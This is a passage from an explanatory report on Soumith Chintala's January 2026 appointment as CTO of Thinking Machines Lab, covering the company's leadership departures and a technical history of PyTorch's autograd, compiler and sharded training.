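# Soumith Chintala's appointment as CTO of Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026

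## What is Thinking Machines Lab, and what was announced on 14 January 2026?

Thinking Machines Lab is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco that trains its own models and sells Tinker, a service for adapting models to customers' own purposes. Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer (CTO) of OpenAI, launched the company in February 2025 and runs it as chief executive. On 14 January 2026 she announced that Soumith Chintala would replace Barret Zoph as CTO. Chintala had joined about two months earlier from Meta, where he co-created PyTorch, the software that most AI developers use to build and train their models.

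### The company

Murati was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman and before he returned days later, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. She resigned in September 2024 and was talking to investors within a month. In *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, Veeravalli (2026) reports that people close to her saw no clear product vision at that stage. She focused on hiring, especially from OpenAI, where one former employee complained that people who liked research were "being forced to do product".

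Murati announced the company on 18 February 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025), published the same day, lists Zoph on the first team. By then Murati had about 30 researchers, 20 of them from OpenAI. Veeravalli counts six founders, all formerly of OpenAI: Murati; John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder; Zoph, a vice president of research there who worked on turning raw models into usable assistants; Lilian Weng, a vice president of research there who worked on safety; and Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz, senior technical staff there who worked on large-scale training and evaluation.

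PYMNTS's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Announces Launch of Thinking Machines Lab* lists three aims from Murati's launch post: to help people adapt AI systems to their own needs, to develop foundations for more capable systems, and to foster a culture of open science. The company's website says that infrastructure quality is also a top priority, because researchers get more done with computers and software that are reliable, efficient and easy to use. It lists PyTorch among the projects its staff had worked on. Murati committed the company to open science nine months before Chintala joined, so that commitment can't have come from him, although some of these descriptions of the company also fit his career.

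In July 2025 the company confirmed that it had raised about $2 billion in a seed round, a start-up's first substantial round of investment. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*, calls it the largest on record. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the network equipment maker Cisco, the trading firm Jane Street and the government of Albania, where Murati comes from, also invested. The company had no revenue or product at the time, as DealStreetAsia reported in *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b*.

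Press reports value the company at either $10 billion or $12 billion in that round, depending on whether they include the $2 billion of new cash. Bloomberg Law's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gives the value before the investment. By November 2025 Murati was discussing a further round at a $50 billion valuation, but she had not closed one when Chintala took over.

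Thinking Machines is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. Murati has enough voting power on the board to decide any question, so she presumably chose the CTO. The company had roughly 100 employees in January 2026, according to the newspaper report *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*.

### Some vocabulary

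A language model is in practice a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it processes the text a user gives it. Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters, according to the company's *Inkling* (2026).

Training sets those numbers. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over huge amounts of data and make it predict each next piece. Software compares each prediction with what came next and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. After enough pre-training, a model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it won't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers fix that in post-training by training the model further on examples of good answers, or by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Post-training was Zoph's speciality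 at OpenAI.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular task or user. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes it as honing a general-purpose model to do especially well in one domain. For example, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates buys Tinker to improve AI performance on financial tasks (Ghaffary, *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, 2026). Fine-tuning and post-training are mechanically similar, and differ mostly in who does the training and how general they want the result to be.

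All of this depends on infrastructure, meaning the computers on which a company trains and serves its models and the software that runs them. A large model does not fit on a single chip, so engineers spread the work over many machines, which must constantly exchange results and stay synchronised. According to Veeravalli, training jobs would often fail partway through because of a hardware error or a synchronisation bug, and teams then lost data and faced a long restart. Infrastructure engineers try to prevent such failures, recover quickly from the ones they can't prevent, and keep expensive chips from sitting idle.

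The terms "open source" and "open weights" both matter in Chintala's case. Open-source software, such as PyTorch, has code that anyone may read, change and redistribute. An open-weights model has weights that anyone may download. In Ghaffary's definition, developers can customise such a model without seeing its training data or source code. They can run and fine-tune it, but they can't repeat its training without those materials. Reporters often don't distinguish between the two terms. Kahn and Goldman describe Tinker as a tool for fine-tuning an "open source" model, while Veeravalli more precisely calls the models that Tinker offers "open weight".

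A chief technology officer is the executive responsible for a company's technical work. At an AI company that can include deciding what to train, which teams get the computers and what software everybody builds on, but companies divide these decisions differently. Thinking Machines also has a chief scientist, Schulman. Veeravalli reports that in the week they left, Zoph, Metz and a third researcher, Sam Schoenholz, proposed that Murati give Zoph final say over technical decisions, which suggests that he did not have it as CTO.

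AI companies give the title "member of technical staff" to researchers and engineers of any seniority, from recent graduates to people who have run large organisations elsewhere. Chintala's move from member of technical staff to CTO in two months was therefore probably not a rise from the bottom of the company to near the top.

### The announcement

Murati posted the news on X on Wednesday 14 January, at 4:13 PM according to Veeravalli. New India Abroad, a news outlet for the Indian diaspora, reproduced the four-sentence post. Murati first wrote that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph. She then named Chintala as the new CTO, gave her reasons for choosing him and wrote that the company could not be more excited.

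Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, who ran its products, posted 58 minutes later, at 5:11 PM, that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were all joining OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) quotes her as writing that the move had been "in the works for several weeks". Zoph would report to Simo, and the other two to Zoph. Veeravalli gives no time zone, but the times are almost certainly Pacific, because that would put Simo's post at 1:11 AM UTC on 15 January, shortly before the 1:32 timestamp on Bloomberg's story. The Information, a technology news site, also puts the gap between the posts at an hour.

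Murati's post said only that one executive had left and a colleague was replacing him. The second post, an hour later, showed that two of the company's founders were leaving together, along with Schoenholz, whom Kahn and Goldman describe as a member of the founding team. Tulloch had already left for Meta in October 2025, so only Murati, Schulman and Weng remained of the six founders. Chintala, whom Murati had named as the new CTO, was not a founder.

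She explained her choice briefly, calling Chintala a "brilliant and seasoned leader" who had made important contributions to AI for more than a decade, and "a major contributor to our team". He had been on the team for only about eight weeks, and she did not describe his work there. She also did not mention Meta or PyTorch, which Chintala is known for, though most of her readers on X would have known about his work on PyTorch already.

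Murati did not say in her announcement what Chintala would be in charge of, or what he would do differently from Zoph. She announced no change of strategy and no new product. She gave no public reason for Zoph's exit, although she told staff that the company had fired him for "unethical conduct". Simo told OpenAI's staff that she did not share that concern. Murati also did not mention Metz and Schoenholz. It is unclear whether she knew at 4:13 that they were leaving too, but they and Zoph had brought their complaints to her together that same week, so the news is unlikely to have been a complete surprise.

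The post therefore doesn't establish that Thinking Machines was turning towards infrastructure or open source. Murati may have had that in mind, but she could have written the same four sentences because she had just lost her CTO and wanted to name a respected successor before a competitor broke the news.

### Chintala's route to the post

Chintala grew up in Hyderabad, studied at the Vellore Institute of Technology and took a master's degree in computer science at New York University. He joined Facebook's AI research group in 2014, according to *Soumith Chintala*, a speaker biography from the conference organiser AI Engineer. New India Abroad credits him with more than two decades of industry experience, but Murati's "over a decade" fits these dates better.

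Chintala announced on 6 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, Chintala (2025) wrote that he had spent eleven years at Meta, nearly all of his professional life, and had led PyTorch for almost eight. He did not name his next employer, saying only that he needed to "do something small again". His last day was 17 November, according to his post on X, quoted in New India Abroad's *Indian American AI pioneer Soumith Chintala to leave Meta*.

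Two days later, on 19 November, the Indian news site LatestLY reported that Murati had hired Chintala. His personal website also lists press coverage of the move under 2025. He joined as a member of technical staff. His old friend Tulloch had made the opposite move that autumn, returning to Meta from Thinking Machines. Tulloch had mentored Chintala during his difficult first months at Facebook, and Chintala thanked him warmly in the farewell.

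Chintala became CTO on 14 January 2026, eight weeks after his hiring was reported. He still appears to hold the post. AI Engineer's biography of him, which is undated but mentions the January promotion, describes him in the present tense as the company's chief technology officer.

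## Why did the company need a new CTO?

Murati needed a new CTO because she fired the previous one, Barret Zoph, on 14 January 2026. Two days earlier, he, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz had met her to complain about the company's direction. OpenAI had been recruiting all three for weeks, so Zoph would probably have left soon anyway. Thinking Machines and OpenAI have given different accounts of why she fired him.

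### The dismissal

Murati told her staff about the firing at an all-hands meeting that Wednesday. A person familiar with the matter told The Information that she cited poor performance and speaking with competitors. Kahn and Goldman instead quote the phrase "unethical conduct", from the tech publication Core Memory. *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, an issue of the journalist Alex Heath's newsletter Sources, says Wired reported something more serious, that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors.

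Fidji Simo, who had just hired Zoph for OpenAI, gave her staff a different account in a memo the same day. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was considering leaving, that Murati had fired him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics.

The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal's sources said Murati discovered in summer 2025 that Zoph was dating a junior colleague who did not report to him. Zoph told the Journal that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company". He said it had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him as a reason, and that any suggestion otherwise was false and defamatory.

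These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Murati may have given her staff reasons that she never gave Zoph. Simo's post on X confirmed that he had been speaking with a competitor. The newspaper report *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* dates his talks with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to October 2025 and says that he held them without Murati's knowledge. But discussing a job with a competitor is very different from giving it confidential information. The allegation that he shared such information rests on Wired's report, and Simo rejected the general charge of misconduct in her memo.

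As background to the complaint about his performance, the Journal's sources said Zoph took a break from work in 2025 and returned in July as a technical contributor with fewer responsibilities. Zoph replied that managers often return to technical work, that he had done it for two months and joined several projects, and that he took time off in the winter because of an illness and a death in his family. Thinking Machines may therefore have had a CTO in a reduced role for part of 2025. Murati may have hired Chintala that November as a possible successor, but this is a guess, and she had plenty of reason to hire the co-creator of PyTorch anyway.

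Metz and Schoenholz resigned during the all-hands meeting, in separate posts on the company's Slack. Their resignations caught Murati off guard, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. That would explain why her post on X mentioned only Zoph, if she wrote it before they quit.

### The argument over the company's direction

The meeting on Monday 12 January is more relevant to the succession than the quarrel about Zoph's conduct. At Schoenholz's request, Murati met with him, Zoph and Metz, all of whom she had worked with at OpenAI. *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* describes the three men as deeply unhappy with the company's direction. It was behind its rivals in releasing products, it was struggling to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, and Murati had not made the deal with a larger company that they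 had urged. They also wanted Zoph to have more decision-making power. According to The Independent, Murati responded by asking Zoph why he hadn't been doing his job in recent months.

The three had a reasonable case on products. Thinking Machines had one product, Tinker, released in October 2025. People close to the company told Heath that it lacked a clear product or business strategy, and he reported that it had not been training its own foundation model, a large general-purpose model. Murati had seen the problem herself. The Information reported that in summer 2025, after several of her researchers turned down offers from Meta, she sent her staff a flattering article about the refusals but warned them not to gloat, because the company hadn't yet built a product.

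By January she did have a plan. The Decoder mentions a consumer voice assistant and the company's own models, both due in 2026. A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with Thinking Machines employees told Kahn and Goldman that there had been frustration over the unclear product direction, but that these issues "have been resolved more recently". The researcher may have had this plan in mind.

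That is hard to reconcile with the meeting on 12 January. Perhaps most of the staff now knew what they were building, but three of the most senior people disliked the plan or doubted that Murati could carry it out. Their request that Zoph get more authority fits this reading, because people who think a plan is wrong tend to want someone else to decide. But the researcher was an outsider with second-hand information, so the remark is weak evidence.

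Murati had also been struggling to close a funding round for a couple of months, according to Heath's newsletter. The departures can only have made this harder. Several existing investors told The Information on the night of the announcement that it had caught them completely off guard.

A sale would have been a way out, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approached Murati about buying the company in 2025. Heath's sources say the talks didn't get far. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) puts the reported offer, which Murati rejected, at roughly $1 billion. If that figure is right, Meta offered about half of what investors put into the company in its seed round alone, which would explain why she refused. Murati had also grown closer to the chief executive of Anthropic, another large AI company, but that didn't lead to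 a deal either.

Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had wanted Murati to strike a deal. She replaced Zoph with Chintala, who had just left Meta, the most obvious buyer, for somewhere smaller. He was unlikely to press her to sell the company to Meta.

### The expertise that left

Zoph had led post-training at OpenAI, and Thinking Machines lost that experience when he left. The company needed it for its own planned models and for Tinker, whose customers do similar work. Metz knew about large training runs and evaluation, which means measuring what a model can do. Schoenholz was one of the company's leading researchers.

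The departures left the company with a bigger gap in infrastructure than in building assistants. Among the founders, only Metz and Andrew Tulloch had specialised in infrastructure, and Murati lost both within about three months, starting with Tulloch, who went to Meta. The company still had a senior person who knew how to make an assistant, its chief scientist John Schulman, who had helped design ChatGPT, according to Veeravalli.

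Chintala's experience is therefore closer to Metz's and Tulloch's than to Zoph's. But Murati had lost people in both fields in quick succession, so she may not have meant to change the company's direction by replacing a post-training specialist with an infrastructure specialist.

### Departures and arrivals

The best-known departures run from October 2025 to July 2026:

| Date | Who left | Position | Destination |
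|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder | Meta |
| January 2026 | Barret Zoph | Co-founder and CTO | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Luke Metz | Co-founder | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Sam Schoenholz | Founding team | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Two other researchers | Research staff | One to OpenAI |
| March 2026 | Joshua Gross | Founding engineer, built Tinker | Meta |
| March 2026 | Devendra Chaplot | Founding team | xAI |
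| July 2026 | Lilian Weng | Co-founder | OpenAI |

Meta had approached more than a dozen Thinking Machines researchers in August 2025, by Veeravalli's account. According to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*, Meta pursued Tulloch after failing to buy the company, with a package said to be worth up to $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that figure "ridiculous", and a Thinking Machines spokesperson said that Tulloch was leaving for personal reasons. In September 2026, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch was already leaving, having waited until Meta launched its new Muse models.

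Zoph's exit set off the largest group of departures. Five people left the roughly 100-person company that week, and about nine more followed them to OpenAI or had offers from it. Gross's exit in March was also awkward, because he had built the only product Thinking Machines was selling.

Weng's case seems different. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and that her health could not sustain the stress and workload. OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was rejoining the company to work on using AI to build better AI. Those seven months began around the time of the January departures, although she did not connect the two. Of the six founders, only Murati and Schulman remain.

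The Next Web counted nine departures from the wider founding team by April 2026 and concluded that Murati had lost most of the team she built the company around. The following month, Business Insider, as relayed by The American Bazaar, counted about 13, with seving going to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to xAI. Business Insider puts this at only around a third of the founding team, so "most" looks like an exaggeration. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI retains 67% of its researchers. The two figures may cover different periods, but on this rough comparison Thinking Machines was losing early staff at a rate that is not unusual for the industry, although losing four of its six founders is much worse.

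Murati hired faster than people left. The company had more than 150 employees by May 2026, about 50 more than in January. The American Bazaar cites Chintala, the most prominent recruit, as evidence that the company can still attract talent, but he joined before the January departures.

### Pay, computing and products

Kahn and Goldman suggest that young AI companies like Thinking Machines lose staff because they can't match the pay at larger rivals, may not get enough chips, and have few products and vague business plans.

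There is good evidence that pay was a reason for the departures. The former OpenAI researcher said that they "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Business Insider reported that some founding members received offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. Larger companies can also provide more of an employee's pay in cash, or in shares that can soon be sold, whereas shares in a start-up may end up worthless.

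But Meta was already making very large offers in summer 2025, and all the researchers in The Information's account refused them, so something must have changed by the winter. One likely factor is the "one-year cliff", a common rule under which employees who leave within their first year forfeit all their shares. Murati's earliest recruits reached that mark around the start of 2026, so they could leave and keep part of their stake. Meanwhile, the stalled funding round made the rest of that stake look less valuable. Ordinary staff still seem to have been hard to lure away. A recruiter told Business Insider he had resorted to advertising $1.5 million in cash in the subject lines of his messages to them, more than three times the salaries on the company's careers page.

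The case for scarce computing as a cause is weaker. Kahn and Goldman argue that Nvidia gives priority to the biggest buyers of its chips, which is plausible, but they cite nobody at Thinking Machines who complained of a shortage. They also point out that a company with few customers can spend most of its computing on research. Murati has since signed a computing agreement with Nvidia, so she clearly wanted more, but *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines* does not list computing among the grievances it attributes to the three men.

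The wish to work on products probably explains why Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left better than pay alone does. They first asked their chief executive to reorganise the company, which people who only want a larger salary don't usually do. The motives overlap, though, because a sale might also have let the founders turn their shares into money. Kahn and Goldman note that all three went to work under Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, rather than under its head of research, Mark Chen, which may mean that they wanted to build things people would use. The former researcher gave a less flattering explanation, that Simo saw a chance to damage a competitor's fundraising. She could have had that in mind and still have offered them the work they wanted.

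## What did Chintala build at Meta, and how does PyTorch work?

Chintala began PyTorch in 2016 with a few colleagues at Facebook AI Research (FAIR), and hundreds of people have worked on it since. He also helped build FAIR's first computing cluster and co-wrote papers on image generation and household robots. Other people designed much of PyTorch's best-known technology, so his record is partly in engineering and partly in leading engineers.

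### What a training framework does

Training a model takes a huge amount of arithmetic on arrays of numbers. A training framework such as PyTorch stores the arrays, runs the arithmetic on fast chips and works out how each weight should change. Without one, developers would have to write the code for all of this themselves.

PyTorch users call the arrays tensors. A colour photograph, for example, is a tensor with three dimensions: height, width and colour. Each tensor is stored in the memory of one device, often a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. The user writes a program in Python, a popular but fairly slow programming language, and PyTorch does the heavy calculations in faster code, mostly C++.

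In an interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Open Source AI is AI we can Trust*, Chintala said that PyTorch offers about 1,000 operations on tensors. He said the fastest way to carry out an operation depends on the tensors' shapes and the chip's memory layout, so his team had to prepare hundreds of variants of each one. He thought a much simpler framework would have to support fewer kinds of model or make users wait a long time while it searched for the fastest code.

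Python is slow, but this matters less in PyTorch because the main processor only has to queue instructions for the GPU. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) recorded this while training an image model for *PyTorch*, the main paper on the library. The GPU took about three times as long to do the work as the main processor took to queue it, so the GPU was almost never idle.

Torch7, PyTorch's predecessor, only occasionally cleared unused tensors from memory, so its users scattered manual clean-up commands through their programs to try to avoid memory errors. PyTorch counts how many parts of a program still refer to each tensor and frees its memory as soon as the count reaches zero.

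### How PyTorch works out the change to each weight

Automatic differentiation is the part of PyTorch that tells a developer how to improve a model. Take a model with a single weight, w, which predicts an answer by multiplying w by an input, x. Suppose that w is 2, x is 3 and the correct answer is 5. One step of training then goes as follows:

1. The model predicts w·x = 2 × 3 = 6.
2. The prediction is 1 too high. Squaring this gives an error of 1, which is the number that training tries to reduce.
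3. PyTorch works backwards from the error. The squared error changes at a rate of 2 × 1 = 2 for each unit of change in the prediction, and the prediction changes by 3 for each unit of change in w, because x is 3. Multiplying the two rates gives 2 × 3 = 6, the gradient.
4. The gradient is positive, so raising w would raise the error, and w should come down. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × 6 = 1.94.

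The model now predicts 5.82, and the squared error falls from 1 to about 0.67. Repeating the process brings the prediction closer to 5. The developer writes the first two steps as ordinary arithmetic, and PyTorch does the third and fourth in response to short commands.

A developer could also estimate the gradient by changing the weight slightly and measuring how the error changes. Raising w to 2.001 changes the squared error to about 1.006, which gives an estimate of 6.009. This is close enough, but it takes a separate run of the model for every weight, and large models have billions of weights. PyTorch gets all the gradients in one backward pass. It can do this because each training calculation ends in a single number, the error, and the gradients share many of the steps that work back from it.

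This method is called reverse-mode automatic differentiation, and PyTorch's developers did not invent it. Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014), in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, point out that it is older and more general than backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard name for the same procedure in neural networks, the type of model behind almost all current AI. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes the method as partly symbolic and partly numerical: the software applies the rules of calculus but keeps track of numbers instead of writing out a formula for the whole derivative.

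PyTorch has to store some values from the forward calculation to do this. In the example it needs x, because the gradient depends on it. If the program overwrote x with 10 before the backward pass, a framework that didn't check for changes would calculate a gradient of 20 instead of 6, and the user might never notice. PyTorch keeps a version number for each tensor and can stop with an error if the data it needs has changed. Chintala counts this among the team's own innovations.

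### Recording the computation as the program runs

To work backwards from the error, a framework needs a record of the operations that produced it. Users of Google's TensorFlow, PyTorch's main early rival, first described the whole computation as a graph of operations and the data flowing between them, then fed data through it. According to *TensorFlow* (2016), an early paper on the system, most users set up a graph once and ran it thousands or millions of times.

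*TensorFlow Doing HPC* (2019) explains that having the whole graph before running it lets the software find operations to run in parallel and merge consecutive ones. But a user who wants the model to behave differently for different inputs can use only the constructs the graph format allows.

PyTorch makes a new record every time the program runs. Suppose the developer of the one-weight model uses an ordinary Python "if" statement to double the prediction whenever x is negative. When x is 3, Python skips the doubling, and PyTorch's record contains only the multiplication by w. When x is −3, Python does the doubling, PyTorch adds it to the record, and the backward pass includes the extra factor of 2. PyTorch doesn't need to analyze the "if" statement, because it records only the operations that ran. Loops work the same way, so a model can run one step for each word in a sentence of any length.

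Debugging is easier for the same reason. The prediction of 6 exists as soon as Python runs the line that calculates it, so the developer can print it, or pause the program there and inspect it with a standard debugger. In a fixed-graph program, the corresponding line only adds a multiplication to the plan, so there is no number to look at yet.

Paszke and colleagues credit two earlier frameworks, Chainer and DyNet, with pioneering this approach for writing models. They say Chainer was slow, while DyNet and Torch used a faster language than Python but were less expressive. PyTorch made the approach fast in Python and extended it beyond the model to loading data, adjusting weights and the rest of training.

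Researchers strongly preferred it. TensorFlow already offered a similar mode by 2019, and *TensorFlow Doing HPC* predicted that it would become the default. Ansel, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *PyTorch 2* that users' preferences had pushed frameworks built on fixed graphs to switch. They are describing their own project's success, but TensorFlow's change is good evidence for their claim.

### Who built PyTorch

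Chintala came to PyTorch through Torch7, an earlier framework used through Lua, a much less popular language than Python. Ronan Collobert, Clément Farabet and Koray Kavukcuoglu wrote it around 2010. Chintala had already contributed to another framework, EBLearn, and had worked on pedestrian detection in Yann LeCun's laboratory at New York University, according to AI Engineer. He got involved in Torch7 in 2012 and became an official maintainer in April 2014. He also ran public speed tests of frameworks' code for convolution, the main operation in the image models of the time.

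According to *PyTorch's design origins* (Chintala, 2023), Chintala and several other Torch7 contributors, most of them outside Facebook, began separating Torch7's fast numerical code from Lua in late 2015 so that they could use it elsewhere. Adam Paszke, a student in this group, wrote to Chintala in early 2016 looking for an internship. FAIR's Torch team then had about three people: Chintala, Gregory Chanan and Trevor Killeen. Chintala asked Paszke to come and build the next version of Torch.

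Sam Gross, who was between projects, and Zeming Lin, who often praised Chainer to the others, joined full-time. Natalia Gimelshein and Adam Lerer helped part-time. The team kept Torch7's code for calculations but wrote the new design from scratch. Besides Chainer, they drew on torch-autograd, an automatic differentiation library for Torch based on the Python library autograd. They named their own version "torch.autograd" because they thought "autograd" was the general term, and later apologised to the people who had coined it.

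The team was still very small when it released PyTorch in January 2017. Chintala (2022) recalls in *Decisions and Pivots on PyTorch* that, for a class project, Paszke and three undergraduate friends wrote the first version of PyTorch's distributed training software, which spreads work over several machines.

The 2019 paper has 21 authors, with Paszke first and Chintala last. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work on a paper, and the last is often the senior author. That order fits Chintala's account, in which he recruited Paszke, set the task and helped with the design, while Paszke did much of the original building. "Co-creator" therefore seems a fair description of Chintala, but "inventor" would overstate his role. Paszke and colleagues also thank Andrew Tulloch, who later co-founded Thinking Machines, among the project's contributors.

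In his farewell, Chintala says he designed and managed PyTorch, wrote documentation, prepared releases, fixed bugs and promoted it. He puts its adoption in AI at over 90%. He doesn't say what that figure measures, but PyTorch's dominance is not in serious doubt.

### How fast PyTorch was in 2019

Paszke and colleagues set out four design principles. PyTorch should feel like normal Python. It should put researchers first by hiding complexity from them. It should be fast, though they would accept losing 10% of its speed, but not 100%, for a much simpler framework. Last, they preferred a simple, slightly incomplete design to a complete one that would be hard to maintain, because this left them time to add features and keep up with a fast-moving field.

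To test whether they had given up too much speed, PyTorch's developers trained six models on one GPU with PyTorch and up to five other frameworks. The first four models in the table process images, GNMTv2 translates text, and NCF makes recommendations.

| Model | PyTorch | TensorFlow | Fastest framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images per second) | 1,547 | 1,422 | MXNet, 1,554 |
| VGG-19 (images per second) | 119 | 66 | PyTorch |
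| ResNet-50 (images per second) | 212 | 200 | Chainer, 219 |
| MobileNet (images per second) | 463 | 216 | PaddlePaddle, 557 |
| GNMTv2 (tokens per second) | 15,512 | 9,631 | PyTorch |
| NCF (samples per second) | 5.4 million | 4.8 million | PyTorch |

PyTorch was the fastest on three models and within 17% of the fastest on the others. It was faster than TensorFlow on all six, although its small lead on AlexNet means little because the results varied so much between runs. On translation and recommendation, PyTorch was compared only with TensorFlow.

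Paszke and colleagues attribute the close results to all the frameworks using the same Nvidia libraries for most of the computation. The experiment therefore shows that recording the computation afresh each time slowed PyTorch very little on these models and this chip. It doesn't show that PyTorch's own code for doing the calculations was better than other frameworks' code. But the team mainly needed to show that researchers could have the convenience without a large loss of speed, and the experiment was good evidence of that.

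### How a compiler made PyTorch faster

Running operations one at a time is inefficient, and the inefficiency grew as chips improved. Suppose a program doubles every number in a tensor, adds 1 to each and then replaces any negative results with zero. Without a compiler, the GPU reads the tensor from memory and writes it back three times. A compiler given all three operations can fuse them into one, so the GPU reads and writes only once. Frameworks with fixed graphs could do this fairly easily because they had the whole graph before running it.

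By Chintala's account, the team decided after PyTorch's 0.3 release that faster hardware made a compiler essential, although Gross disagreed. They went through five designs before finding one they were happy with.

Ansel and colleagues explain why the earlier attempts failed. One tool ran the program on an example input and saved the operations it performed. Their example is a program that adds 1 to each number in its input if more than one is non-zero, and otherwise subtracts 1. If the tool records the program running on [0, 0], it saves only the subtraction. The saved version then returns [0, 0] for the input [1, 1], when the right answer is [2, 2].

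Another tool, part of a system called TorchScript, analysed the Python code itself, so it could handle both branches. But it supported only part of the Python language, and one unsupported feature made the whole program unusable. Ansel and colleagues had heard of people spending weeks or months adapting a large model to it.

Chintala said in 2022 that TorchScript had been "a rough ride". The PyTorch team had merged with Caffe2, another Facebook framework, partly to get more funding, and for about two years it focused the compiler on running finished models in products. He thought researchers might have put up with TorchScript's restrictions if it had made their programs ten times faster, but the team had not concentrated on speed.

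PyTorch 2, officially released in March 2023, took a different approach, using a compiler with two main parts, TorchDynamo and TorchInductor. When Python is about to run a function, TorchDynamo reads the function's low-level instructions and collects the PyTorch operations into a graph. If it reaches something it can't handle, it ends the graph, lets Python run that part normally and starts a new graph afterwards. TorchInductor then turns each graph into fused code for the chip. PyTorch saves the result along with a set of checks, for example on the sizes of the tensors, and reuses it only while the checks pass. Users turn on the compiler with a single command, torch.compile.

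Ansel and colleagues tested the compiler on more than 180 models. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, it made training 1.41 times as fast on average and running a trained model 2.27 times as fast. TorchDynamo handled 93% of the models in the most varied of their three sets, compared with 45% for TorchScript. Much of the speed gain came from fusion and a closely related technique. When the researchers turned both off in one experiment, compiled models trained at 0.59 times the speed of uncompiled ones, because the compiler breaks large operations into small pieces and relies on fusion to put them back together.

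These timings leave out compile time, which matters little in a training run that lasts weeks. They also leave out the final adjustment of the weights and cover only one GPU. Training a large model involves a lot of communication between GPUs, which fusing operations doesn't speed up, so the gain there may well be smaller.

The 2019 and 2024 results are consistent because they come from different comparisons. The 2019 paper compared PyTorch with rival frameworks and showed that it was close to the fastest. The 2024 paper compared it with what the hardware could do with better generated code, and showed that it could still become much faster. GPUs had also become much faster at arithmetic, so slow memory access probably took up a larger share of the total time.

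The later paper has 49 authors, with Jason Ansel first and Chintala again last. The compiler is best described as the work of a large team on a project Chintala led. Some team members worked for other companies, including OpenAI and Intel.

### How PyTorch splits a large model across processors

A large language model presents a more basic problem, because it doesn't fit in the memory of one GPU. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out how much memory training takes under a common method. For each parameter, the GPUs must hold:

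- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, at low precision;
- 2 bytes for its gradient;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter, so that very small changes don't get lost in rounding;
- 8 bytes for two running averages, based on past gradients, that the software uses to choose the size of each step.

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, a figure that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. Training a model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes about 1.12 terabytes of memory. A widely used type of GPU has 80 gigabytes, so training takes at least fourteen of them. On the same assumptions, Thinking Machines' first model, Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, would need 15.6 terabytes, or 195 such GPUs.

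Fourteen is a bare minimum, because the GPUs also have to store the intermediate results of the forward calculation until the backward pass uses them, and these can take up tens of gigabytes.

PyTorch's original method of using several GPUs put a complete copy of the model on every GPU, gave each one different training examples and averaged the gradients. This speeds up training, but every GPU still needs enough memory for the whole model.

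Sharding instead divides the model among the GPUs. With eight GPUs, each permanently stores an eighth of the parameters, gradients and other data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a figure of 140 gigabytes per GPU for the 70-billion-parameter model, which is still too much for an 80-gigabyte GPU. With 16 GPUs, each stores 70 gigabytes.

A GPU can't do its calculations with only a fraction of the parameters, so the GPUs lend each other the missing pieces when they need them. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *PyTorch FSDP*, describe how PyTorch's version, called Fully Sharded Data Parallel, does this. It treats the model as a series of units, each made up of one or more layers, and handles them in turn:

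1. Before a unit runs, every GPU collects the rest of that unit's parameters from the others.
2. Each GPU runs the complete unit on its own training examples, then deletes the borrowed parameters.
3. On the backward pass, the GPUs collect the parameters again and calculate gradients.
4. They combine their gradients, and each GPU keeps only the part that matches the parameters it stores.
5. After the backward pass, each GPU updates its own share of the weights.

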